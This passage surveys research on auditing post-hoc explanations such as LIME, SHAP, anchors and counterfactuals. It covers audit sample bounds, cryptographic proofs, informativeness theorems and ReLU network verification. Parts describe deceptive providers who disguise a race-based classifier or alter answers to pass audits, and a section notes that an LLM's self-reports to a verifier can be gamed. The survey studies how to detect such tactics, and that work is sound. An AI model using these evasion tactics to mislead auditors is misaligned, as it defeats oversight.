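Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a provider can build a classifier that discriminates against real people while its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. One of their classifiers used only race to predict reoffending in COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida. When they disguised it, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every test defendant, although the classifier still decided every case by race. SHAP was harder to fool. It ranked the irrelevant feature above race for 84% of defendants, and the disguised classifier agreed with the original on only 91% of cases.

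Like the deceptive classifier in the CLIME experiment, this one relies on the explainers querying unrealistic inputs. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) proves that a model's behaviour on invalid inputs can't affect the output of an explainer confined to valid ones. Nobody has tested that method against attacks designed for it. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues repeated the COMPAS experiment in *SHLIME* (2025) and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detect hidden bias substantially better than the original methods. Both defences assume that the auditor can run the explainer or at least control how the provider runs it.

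### An audit from decisions and explanations alone

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an auditor with much less access. This auditor receives a random sample of inputs from the population, with the label and the provider's explanation for each, but can't choose the inputs or see the weights. Applicants who pool their decision letters have this kind of access.

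An explanation in this framework consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that should match the network there. For Anchors, these are a box and a single label. For gradient methods, they are a ball and a linear classifier, although the methods usually leave the size of the ball unstated. Three quantities describe the explanations:

- **Local loss:** the share of the data in a region on which the simple classifier and the network disagree.
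- **Explainability loss:** the share of inputs whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ, a threshold that the auditor chooses.
- **Locality:** the smallest share of the data that falls inside any explanation's region.

For example, the earlier rule for the diamond network has a precision of 92%, so its local loss is 8%. The rule is acceptable if γ is 10% but not if γ is 5%.

The auditor estimates the explainability loss from a sample. Because the sample comes from the real population, it can expose the disguised COMPAS classifier. If enough other defendants fall inside an explanation's region, the auditor will see that their labels depend on race. A low explainability loss is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the provider, and Günther and colleagues argue that even a faithful explanation can be uninformative.

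### Why small regions take so much data

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a simple audit that works if the explanations' regions are large enough. The auditor splits the sample in two. For each explanation in one part, the auditor finds the inputs from the other part that fall inside its region and counts how many contradict it. The estimate is the share of explanations with too many contradictions. If a region holds a share λ of the data, called the locality, the auditor needs about k/λ random inputs to get k of them inside it, so the sample size grows in proportion to 1/λ.

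They also prove that no auditor can do much better in general. Let ε be the larger of two tolerances, one for the estimated loss and one for the threshold γ. If both are below 1/48, then for any auditor and any locality λ, there is a classifier and an explainer for which that auditor, given fewer than

c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

inputs, gets the estimate wrong at least a third of the time. Here c₀ and c₁ are constants. As ε shrinks, the power of λ approaches 1, which matches the simple audit.

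The auditor cannot avoid this bound by combining weak evidence from many regions. Suppose the auditor sees one input from each region and sets γ at 15%. If every explanation has a local loss of 10%, about 10% of the inputs will contradict their explanations. The same is true if half of the explanations have no errors and the other half have a local loss of 20%. But the explainability loss is zero in the first case and 50% in the second. The auditor can distinguish them only by seeing at least two inputs from the same region. The proof constructs pairs of cases that look identical until the auditor has seen on the order of 1/ε inputs from a single region. With random sampling, this is unlikely until the sample size approaches 1/λ.

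The theorem assumes that, at every point, at least one feature varies continuously across the population, which excludes purely categorical data. It also assumes that the locality is smaller than the square of the tolerance for the estimated loss.

The lower bound is a worst case. It shows that every auditor has hard cases at every locality, but not that every explainer with small regions is hard to audit. In the proof, small regions fill the whole input space. If only a few inputs had small regions, the auditor could ignore them, because the tolerance allows for a small share of mistakes. Some explanations in the proof also contradict the decision they accompany, which an applicant would notice immediately.

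The two bounds are also far apart in absolute terms. With tolerances of 0.01, a γ of 10% and a locality of one in a million, the constants in the proofs give a lower bound of about 13,000 inputs. The simple audit needs about 2 × 10^14 inputs to give its guarantee at 95% confidence.

### Three concentric spheres

To show how small regions can get, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place data on three spheres with the same centre, a third on each. They label points on the middle sphere, which has radius 1, negative and points on the other two, which lie just inside and just outside it, positive.

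For any point on the outer sphere, an explanation consisting of a ball containing that point and a linear classifier either errs on at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. The coverage limit is 1 in 9 with three features, 1 in 19,683 with ten, and about 1 in 7 × 10^13 with thirty.

This is because each point of the middle sphere has a point of the outer sphere, with the opposite label, almost directly outside it. A flat boundary can separate the two spheres only across a patch so small that they barely curve. Anywhere else, it gives both points in most of these pairs the same label, so one of the two is wrong. In high dimensions, a small patch of a sphere contains almost none of its area.

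For thirty features and tolerances of 0.01, an auditor needs at least about 2 × 10^11 inputs at this locality, or about 25 decisions for every person alive.

The spheres are an extreme example, because few real datasets have opposite labels so close together everywhere. With thirty features, the outer gap is about 3 × 10^−7 and the inner gap is about 3 × 10^−13. A different kind of explanation, which gave the label as a function of distance from the centre, would be exact for the whole population.

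The diamond network is a less contrived example, and each of its four linear regions holds a quarter of the data. A version with thirty features would have 2^30 linear regions, so an explanation limited to the one region where its gradient is exact would cover about a billionth of the data.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg didn't measure the locality of real explainers. They argue that explanations of photographs are too specific to one image to apply to others, and the tiny trust regions that Ecertify found for such explanations support this argument. They accept that Anchors can be auditable on tables with few features. The income rules described earlier covered 7.6% of people on average, so about 10,000 decisions would include 738 people covered by a typical rule, enough to measure the rule's local loss to within five percentage points.

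### Choosing inputs or reading the weights

The lower bound applies only to auditors who can't choose their inputs. The table shows how many queries an auditor needs to measure the local loss of one explanation to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, if the explanation's region contains 1 in 7 × 10^13 data points.

| Auditor's access | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| Random decisions only | About 5 × 10^16 decisions |
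| Queries at inputs drawn from inside the region | 738 queries |
| Full weights | One verifier call, if it proves that the explanation has no errors there |

An auditor who can choose inputs could also estimate the explainability loss by checking about 900 explanations with 2,200 queries each, or about two million queries in total. This total doesn't depend on the number of features or the locality.

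Local loss is a share of real cases, but an auditor who samples uniformly from a box measures a share of its volume. Drawing realistic inputs from a tiny region requires knowing how the population is distributed there. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning Conditional Averages* that this problem can remain even if the auditor knows the classifier completely. They study how to predict the average label in a region around each input, a task that includes auditing rules that state a single label. The amount of data needed depends on the number of separate regions, and if the auditor knows the classifier, only regions that contain both labels count.

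For example, dividing each of the diamond's two features into four bins gives 16 cells. Eight of them contain only one label, apart from isolated corner points. An auditor with the weights can establish this without any data, and a rule that gives the right label for one of these cells is accurate for any population with a continuous distribution. The boundary passes through the other eight, so the auditor still needs data on where people fall within them. If there are infinitely many separate mixed regions, no fixed sample size is enough for every population. Proving that a region contains only one label therefore removes the need for both queries and population data in that region.

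The auditor may also have a smaller goal than estimating the explainability loss, such as refuting a provider's claim that its explanations have no exceptions. One contradiction is enough for that. Among n sampled inputs, there are about n² ways for one to fall inside another's region, so the first overlap typically comes after about 1/√λ inputs. For the spheres with thirty features, that is about 8 million instead of 7 × 10^13. If a tenth of the overlaps are contradictions, finding the first contradiction takes about 26 million inputs. A large company might make that many decisions, but this approach doesn't help an individual who wants to check one particular explanation.

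None of these bounds covers Shapley values, which come with neither a region nor a simple classifier. *Verified SHAP* (2026) instead gives provable bounds on the exact Shapley values of neural networks.

### Counting distinct explanations

The earlier *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) compares inputs that receive identical explanations instead of using regions. It defines consistency as the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also have the same label, and sufficiency as the probability that an input to which an explanation applies has the same label as the input the explanation was written for. For Anchors, sufficiency is the average precision of the rules.

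An auditor can estimate consistency by comparing each sampled input with the others that have the same explanation. An input whose explanation appears only once scores zero, so the sample has to be large relative to the number of distinct explanations. In one test, a decision tree with 2,048 leaves was both the model and the explainer, so the true consistency was 100%. The estimate took 4,300 samples to reach 90%. If the leaves were equally common, about 12% of the sampled inputs would be the only ones in their leaf, which would account for the shortfall. The required sample size grows with the number of leaves, as it does with 1/λ for regions.

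If every explanation is unique, no finite sample is enough to estimate an explainer's consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this by constructing two explainers that give identical explanations on any finite sample, although one has perfect consistency and the other 50%. SHAP comes close to this because two inputs rarely get identical values. On income data, its estimated consistency was 2%, but rounding the values to one decimal place raised it to 95%.

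Exact SHAP values have a true consistency of 100%, because inputs with the same SHAP values have the same total and therefore the same score. But invented values with the right total would also pass this test, so consistency is weak evidence that a provider has divided the total correctly among the features.

Both measures also depend on the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the income data into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency in one group (93%) and SHAP in the other (89%). An auditor would have to repeat the test whenever the population changed.

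### Explanations that make an audit shorter

If the provider is honest, explanations can reduce the number of queries needed to audit the model itself. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider an auditor who wants to know whether changing one feature, such as gender, can change the label. Without explanations, the auditor can query random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If 1% of pairs have different labels, querying 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding one.

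An auditor needs only one closest counterfactual to find which features a linear classifier ignores. The line from the input to the counterfactual is parallel to the weight vector, so the classifier ignores any feature that has the same value in both. For a ReLU network, this conclusion would hold only for one flat piece of the boundary.

Anchors are less reliable for this purpose. In the worst case, the rules add no information to the labels, and the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of features, as it would without explanations. On income data, however, typical rules more than halved the number of queries needed to learn the classifier to a given accuracy.

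For decision trees, the explanation is the path of conditions that leads to the label. In the worst case, an auditor needs as many queries as the tree has nodes, but the averages were much lower for trees of depth 15.

| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

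These savings disappear if the auditor has to check the explanations. Measuring a rule's precision to within one percentage point takes about 18,000 queries, compared with 300 pairs for the random test. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring explanations when the provider is likely to lie. A single query confirms that a counterfactual has a different label, but confirming that no closer input does is much harder and, for some kinds of model, computationally intractable.

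### Answers from the wrong model

All these counts assume that the labels come from the model that makes the real decisions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that a provider can pass a fairness audit by changing a small number of answers. One defence is to include queries whose true answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from the provider's public interface. If the provider changes 2% of its answers at random and the audit contains 50 such queries, the auditor will catch at least one change with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

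*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) reviews other defences, such as hiding the audit queries in a larger set, and points out that an auditor may also collude with the provider.

A similar problem arises when a language model explains its own answers. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) considers a model that reports how much each part of a prompt influenced its answer. A verifier checks the report with a limited number of tests, each of which replaces part of the prompt to see whether the answer changes. If the report affects which parts the verifier tests, a truthful report may not score best.

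Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested when this helps by training small networks to act as auditors. One task was to detect whether a provider had reported the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive for this task, and the early hidden layers helped most. For estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, more queries and computation mattered more than access to the internals. The classifiers in both tasks were small, and better auditing methods might need less access.

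### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Cryptography offers a way to check a provider's calculations while the weights stay secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply this to LIME:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the weights without revealing them, and commits to a secret random number.
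2. The applicant sends an input and another random number. The two random numbers together determine LIME's samples, so the provider can't pick favourable ones.
3. The provider returns the label, the explanation and a proof that both come from the committed weights.
4. The applicant checks the proof.

The researchers tested this on networks with two layers of 16 units and 14 to 23 input features, using 300 samples per explanation. Each proof took up to 1.5 minutes to generate and up to 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most 13 kilobytes. A version that first looks for a nearby boundary point and explains the model there took nearly five minutes per proof.

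The applicant needs no other people's decisions for this check, so locality doesn't affect how many queries it takes. However, the proof shows only that LIME produced the explanation from the committed model, not that the explanation matches the model across a region. The disguised COMPAS classifier would pass, because LIME returns a harmless explanation for it. Yadav and colleagues note that closing this gap would require a further proof about how the provider trained the model.

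## When a correct explanation tells the reader anything new

A cryptographic proof can assure a loan applicant that the lender ran the explanation method correctly on the model it committed to. If the method also has no sampling error, the explanation is a true statement about the network at one input, but the applicant usually wants to know about other inputs, such as next year's application. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that, for most popular methods, the explanation supports no conclusion about other inputs unless the applicant also knows that the network is simple in some specific way.

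### What an explanation rules out

The framework starts with F, the class of functions that the network might compute, given what the reader already knows. For example, F might contain every decision tree of depth at most 10, or every differentiable function. The network's score f(x0) at the input x0 narrows F to F_predict, the functions with the same score at x0. The explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the functions that also have the same explanation at x0.

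An explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, meaning it rules out at least one function that the prediction alone allows. An explanation can meet this condition and still give the reader almost no information. For example, a decision tree's score is constant between its cuts, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. A zero gradient at x0 rules out only the trees with a cut exactly at x0.

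An informative explanation must restrict the scores at other inputs. F_predict contains the functions that were possible before the explanation, and F_explain contains those still possible after it. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability over n randomly drawn inputs, some function in F_predict produces a combination of scores on those inputs that no function in F_explain can produce.

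Requiring an explanation to tell the reader something new is stricter than requiring it to be faithful. An explanation that repeats the score f(x0) is faithful but rules out nothing. Whether an explanation is informative also depends on F, the set of functions the reader considers possible. A gradient and a score together determine a linear function, so the gradient is informative to a reader who knows the function is linear, unless they already knew the gradient.

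### How far away the label changes

Suppose a smooth function has a score of 0.3 and a gradient of (−1, −1) at some input, the same values as the diamond network at (0.5, 0.2). If the function were linear, the nearest label change would be 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.212 away. But if nothing limits how fast the gradient can change, the function could drop sharply and reach zero within a distance of 0.001, or level off and never reach it.

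Limiting the gradient's length doesn't make the gradient informative. If the length never exceeds 2, the label cannot change within a distance of 0.15 from the input, but calculating that distance requires only the score and the limit, not the gradient at the input.

A limit on the curvature makes it possible to bound the distance to the nearest label change. Suppose the score at the input is 0.3, its gradient there has norm √2, and the matrix of second derivatives never exceeds β in norm, so that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. At distance r, the score is then at least 0.3 − √2·r − βr²/2 in every direction, and at most 0.3 − √2·r + βr²/2 in the steepest downhill direction. The distances at which these expressions first reach zero are the lower and upper limits on the distance to the nearest label change.

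| Curvature limit β | Nearest label change is at least | and at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.211 | 0.214 |
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| 10 | 0.141 | No limit |

Once β exceeds about 3.3, the function can curve back up before it reaches zero, so the label might never change.

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) derives the same lower limit for a loss function that is approximately quadratic near the input. It also shows that training can reduce a network's curvature. On CIFAR-10, penalising curvature raised a network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 36.3%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 94.9% to 81.2%. The curvature measurements cover only the areas near sampled images, so they don't give a limit that holds everywhere.

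A ReLU network has no curvature inside a linear region, but its gradient jumps at the bends, so no value of β works across them. The reader needs to know where the bends are instead. On the diamond, a reader who knows that the gradient is the same throughout the quadrant can conclude that the nearest label change is at least 0.2 away, which is the distance to the nearest bend, and at most 0.212 away, which is the distance to the boundary inside the quadrant.

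### Results for each method

The table summarises the theorems of Günther and colleagues. They assume that every part of the input space has some probability of occurring.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with limited slope | Functions with limited slope and curvature |
| Any counterfactual | Continuous functions; trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth; functions with limited slope, if the counterfactual's score is also given |
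| Closest counterfactual | None of the classes studied | Continuous functions; trees of any depth |
| Shapley values | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth |

The closest counterfactual and the perfect anchor are informative on rich classes because each guarantees the label throughout a region. If (0.65, 0.35) is the closest counterfactual to (0.5, 0.2), every input less than 0.21 away from (0.5, 0.2) has the positive label. If (0.8, 0.2) is a counterfactual but not known to be the closest, the reader learns only the label of that point. Practical search methods rarely guarantee that the counterfactual they find is the closest. Finding the closest one along the feature axes isn't enough either, because it guarantees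 labels only along those lines, and inputs drawn at random almost never lie on them.

To prove this for gradients, we take any function g with the same score as f at x0, and draw n inputs at random. None of them is x0, so some small ball around x0 contains none of them. We then build a function that equals f in the inner half of the ball and g outside the ball, with a smooth join between. It has f's gradient at x0 and g's scores at all n inputs, so the gradient doesn't rule out those scores.

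If the slope is limited, the join might be too steep, so the proof instead adds a ripple to g of the form (1/k) sin(kt), where t is the distance from x0 in a chosen direction. The ripple's slope at t = 0 is 1 for every k, but its height never exceeds 1/k. A large enough k therefore changes the gradient at x0 while barely changing the scores nearby. A limit on curvature rules out this method, because the ripple's slope changes at a rate of up to k.

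Shapley values depend on inputs far from x0, but the argument is similar. At (0.5, 0.2), they depend only on the average score and on the scores along the lines x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2. Random inputs miss both lines, so a deep tree can give those inputs any scores and adjust its scores elsewhere to keep the average the same.

### When feature scores do no better than guessing

A feature score doesn't necessarily show how the network responds to that feature. In one study of clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of inference is invalid in general.

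Their theorem covers methods with two properties. The feature scores must add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output on the background data, and in an additive model each feature's score must depend only on that feature's own contribution. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. Suppose someone uses such a score to decide between two hypotheses, such as whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases near the input. For any decision rule, the guaranteed probabilities of being right under the two hypotheses add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

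With a single feature, the Shapley value is the score at the input minus the average score. Two functions can have the same score at the input even though one is rising there and the other is falling. If their values far from the input are adjusted so that their averages match, they also have the same Shapley value, so a reader cannot tell from it which function is rising.

The theorem assumes that some background data lie outside the neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to allow these adjustments. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Gradients don't depend on background data, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients correctly identify the effect of sufficiently small changes.

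Even a simple model's feature scores may not be useful. For functions of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and suitable background data, the sign of the Shapley value at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

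Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the feature scores predicted the direction and size of the effect. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was close to random. The image test may be too hard, since it measured the effect of single pixels and people normally look at whole areas of an image.

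They recommend querying the network about the change of interest instead. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and an examiner wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. Five random queries will detect this with a probability of 92% in the worst case. If ten features can change together, reaching a probability of 90% takes about 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. An applicant with one specific change in mind needs only one query.

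### Whether training makes networks simple enough

These proofs allow the network to be any function in a large class, including some with tiny ripples in awkward places. Training may rarely produce such functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) notes that functions that fit MNIST are much simpler than functions that fit random data. Complex functions far outnumber simple ones, but *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that networks' bias towards simplicity is strong enough to cancel this out.

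However, a bias towards simple functions doesn't exclude complex ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds that networks able to fit their training data perfectly are apparently biased towards some functions but not restricted to them. The theorems therefore still apply, but someone who considers the ripples improbable could reasonably learn something from a gradient.

The experiments support this view more for gradients than for Shapley values. In Bilodeau and colleagues' tests, gradients often predicted the behaviour of the tabular networks. In the ship-and-plane network, following the gradient led to a boundary crossing nearly as close as the closest one found, but the distance estimated from the same gradient could be far too small. A gradient may therefore be useful for finding the direction of a trained network's boundary without giving a reliable estimate of its distance.

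An applicant also can't check whether a bank's network is one of the simple ones, and a bank with something to hide could choose a network that isn't.

### Whether the definition is too strict

By definition, an explanation is informative only if it rules out some combinations of scores with certainty. This seems too strict for anchors. A rule with 95% precision is uninformative on deep trees, because for any finite group of people, some tree gives the rule that precision while making exceptions of whichever members one picks. But the bank's model is fixed before the next applicant arrives. If that applicant is a random member of the group the rule covers, they have a 95% chance of getting the stated label. The rule therefore supports an average-case claim, though not a worst-case claim about any particular person.

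Shapley values likewise give the average score exactly. On the diamond they were 0 and 0.3, which add up to the score of 0.3, so the average is 0. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't yet cover conclusions that hold with high probability, and leave those to later research.

The definition is too lenient in another respect. A tree of depth 20 has up to 1,048,576 leaves. In the arrangement of points used in the proof, it can still fit 1,048,575 further points after a prediction and 1,048,574 after a counterfactual. The counterfactual therefore counts as informative, but the difference would be useless to an applicant. The researchers describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and the framework doesn't measure how much information an explanation contains.

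### Many explanations, images and text

Günther and colleagues extend the negative results to any finite number of explanations, because a rich class contains functions that can satisfy each one by changing their outputs on only a tiny part of the input space. Overlapping imperfect anchors are an exception, since together they can sometimes guarantee the label in a region.

This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which an attacker made accurate copies of small networks from a few hundred counterfactuals. The main attack used closest counterfactuals, which are informative even on rich classes. Fidelity is also an average over test data, so a copy can score well even if no one can rule out exceptions.

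The framework covers only tabular data, but one of its results suggests that Shapley values may be even less informative for images. If all the data lie on the diagonal of a square, Shapley values are uninformative even for functions that are constant on each cell of a fixed grid and average zero. This is because Shapley values depend on scores away from the diagonal, where there are no data, and those scores can take whatever values are needed. Realistic images also fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, although the theorem doesn't cover them. The gradient proofs would need changes to apply to text, because they rely on inputs that can vary continuously.

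### Adding a region to the explanation

A provider can make an explanation informative by stating where it holds. For a gradient, this means adding a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. In the smooth example, adding a radius of 0.25 and a limit of 1 lets the reader work out that the nearest label change is between 0.198 and 0.231 away, however complicated the function is outside that radius.

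*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) puts such information into plain language. One of its cards advises a rejected applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that saving more is fine and that housing doesn't matter, but that opening a checking account would invalidate the advice and changing jobs might. The researchers prove that a counterfactual given with a region where it stays valid is informative even if that region is tiny, so the card also has to state the region's size.

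The card for Shapley values is for a doctor who wants to know how a patient's age affects a predicted risk of heart disease. In one example, the Shapley values for age rose with age among similar patients, but raising this patient's age lowered the predicted risk. The values for other features had also changed with age. The card therefore shows how much the prediction itself changes as age varies across similar patients. If the range is wide, the doctor shouldn't use the Shapley values to predict the effect of age.

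The loan card explains a decision tree, whose splits define the region directly. For a neural network, the provider would have to either prove that the label stays the same throughout the region, or test a sample of points in it and accept that rare exceptions may remain.

### Debugging and high-stakes decisions

Some critics reject post-hoc explanations altogether. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that they cannot help people contest decisions, and that they are unavoidably unstable because they approximate a complex function with a simpler one. But an exact explanation can also be unstable, because the network's own gradient can change abruptly, as the diamond's does at x2 = 0. Critics quoted in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) go further and say that explanations match the model's reasoning only by chance. That is too strong for a closest counterfactual,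 which is a fact about the model's decisions, although it doesn't describe the computation behind them.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends post-hoc explanations as a source of hypotheses for scientists. Scientists routinely learn from simplified models, and an imperfect explanation can suggest a pattern in nature that an experiment can confirm or refute. This defence assumes that the model being explained predicts well, that researchers have access to it and that they test what the explanation suggests.

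Günther and colleagues likewise accept explanations as a rough guide for debugging and exploring data. If a heatmap suggests that an X-ray classifier relies on a watermark, an engineer can remove the watermark and query the classifier again. If the explanation was wrong, the engineer loses a little time. But an applicant who follows a lender's wrong advice for two years doesn't find out until the second application fails.

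## Computing the boundary exactly and proving that no point crosses it

Describing a region makes an explanation more informative only if the network is known to behave as stated throughout that region. Someone with access to the weights can establish this by enumeration or verification. Enumeration lists the network's linear regions and the piece of the decision boundary in each one. Verification proves or refutes a single statement about a region without listing all the linear regions inside it.

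### Tracing every piece of the boundary

Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, compute the decision boundary inside a polygon, which can lie on any two-dimensional slice through the input space. Their method works for networks built from piecewise linear parts, such as ReLU units:

1. Each first-layer unit switches along a straight line in the slice. Calculate where these lines cross each other and the polygon's edges.
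2. Join neighbouring crossings along each line, then find the smallest closed loops. Each loop encloses one linear region of the first layer.
3. Inside each region, the first layer computes a single linear function, so the second-layer units also switch along straight lines there. Use these lines to cut the region into smaller ones, and repeat for every later layer.
4. In each final region, find the line on which the output score equals the threshold. The parts of these lines that lie inside their own regions make up the decision boundary.

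For the diamond network, f = 1 − |x1| − |x2|, and the polygon is the square where x1 and x2 each run from −2 to 2. The axes divide the square into four regions where f is linear, and step 4 finds one edge of the diamond in each. The result is exact apart from rounding, whereas bisection would find the edges one point at a time.

Finding the loops is the hardest step to speed up. SplineCam starts from an edge of the polygon and looks for the shortest route between its two ends that doesn't use that edge. The route and the edge form a loop that encloses a region. Every inner edge borders two regions, so the search follows it once in each direction.

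Humayun and colleagues counted the regions in the same slice for two kinds of network, one fully connected and one convolutional.

| Network | Parameters | Regions, MNIST | Regions, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44,860 | 318 | 1,364 |
| Convolutional | 39,780 | 8,814 | 28,222 |

The convolutional network had more than 20 times as many regions despite having fewer parameters. It applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so each set of weights cuts the slice many times. This fits DeepDIG's earlier result that a convolutional network's boundary was more complicated than a fully connected one's.

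Once the exact boundary is known, one can also sample any number of points on it. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, boundary points between "top" and "trouser" looked like a mixture of both. On MNIST, some boundary points between 2 and 3 clearly looked like a 3, which suggests that the network's boundary was in the wrong place. These images are all weighted combinations of the training images that define the slice, so they show only a small sample of the boundary.

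In another test, the researchers followed a network as it learned to distinguish two breeds of cat. The boundary barely moved between the 50th and 100th passes through the training data, shifted suddenly before the 150th, and stayed almost still from the 200th to the 300th. In one slice, the shift moved the boundary completely out of the polygon.

### Why enumeration stops at slices

In a plane, 100 lines create at most 5,051 regions. In a space with ten features, 100 flat switching surfaces can create about 19 trillion regions, and with 100 or more features, they can create up to 2^100. These figures are for a single layer, and later layers divide the regions further. SplineCam avoids this growth by working in two dimensions, where the number of regions grows at most with the square of the number of lines.

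Computing slices is feasible for large networks. For a single layer of 1,000 units with about 8,000 inputs, SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. However, the VGG16 map is exact for a slightly different network, because Humayun and colleagues replaced one of the max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values, with a layer that averages them.

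If no boundary segment appears inside the polygon, every point of the polygon has the same label. This guarantee covers only the polygon, which has no thickness, so an input almost never lies exactly in it. Distances measured within the polygon also usually overstate how far away the boundary is. With 784 features and a nearly flat boundary, the nearest boundary point in a randomly oriented two-dimensional slice through an input is typically about 20 times as far away as the true nearest one.

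### Why verification is hard

A verifier can handle regions that extend in every dimension because it checks only one property of them, such as whether any input in a box changes the label. In the diamond, the box within 0.25 of (0.5, 0.2) contains some negative points near one corner. But if x1 stays fixed at 0.5 and only x2 varies, from −0.05 to 0.45, the score is 0.5 − |x2|, which never falls below 0.05, so the label stays positive.

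That calculation was easy because the formula is short. A larger network is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off units, so a computer can quickly check each pattern for counterexamples, but n units that can switch inside the box have up to 2^n patterns. The networks of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, have 300 units each, which gives up to 2 × 10^90 patterns, although most never occur.

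Probably no method can avoid this growth for every network. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount, the 2017 paper that introduced the Reluplex verifier proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof shows that a network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each.

The encoding represents true as 1 and false as 0. For example, it turns the condition "a or b or not c" into the unit ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Two more units per variable compute x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero excludes values in between. An input that makes all these quantities zero solves the original problem. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

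NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are much easier. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, includes 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. In 2026, four tools solved all of them.

### Interval bounds

The simplest verification method calculates a range for every unit, one layer at a time. If a layer computes y = Wx + b and its inputs lie between l and u, the lowest possible outputs are

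W⁺l + W⁻u + b

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. Swapping l and u gives the highest possible outputs. A ReLU unit then replaces any negative end of a range with zero.

For the diamond with x1 at 0.5 and x2 between −0.05 and 0.45, the ranges are as follows.

| Unit | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(−x1) | −0.5 | 0 |
| ReLU(x2) | −0.05 to 0.45 | 0 to 0.45 |
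| ReLU(−x2) | −0.45 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 |

The output layer subtracts all four ReLU outputs from 1, so f is at least 1 − 0.5 − 0 − 0.45 − 0.05 = 0. The positive label requires a score above 0, so this bound does not prove that the label is positive. The method combines the highest value of ReLU(x2), at x2 = 0.45, with the highest value of ReLU(−x2), at x2 = −0.05, although no single input produces both.

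Such errors compound with depth. In one experiment, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds for some of the inner layers of digit classifiers and a tighter method for the rest. With two layers, the final bounds matched those of the tighter method almost exactly. With four layers they were off by up to 5.6, and with six by up to 792. All the bounds were still sound, but a range that wide is useless.

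### Linear bounds

The tighter method in that experiment is CROWN. It bounds each unit by straight lines instead of constants, which keeps track of how units depend on the same inputs. If the number entering a ReLU unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

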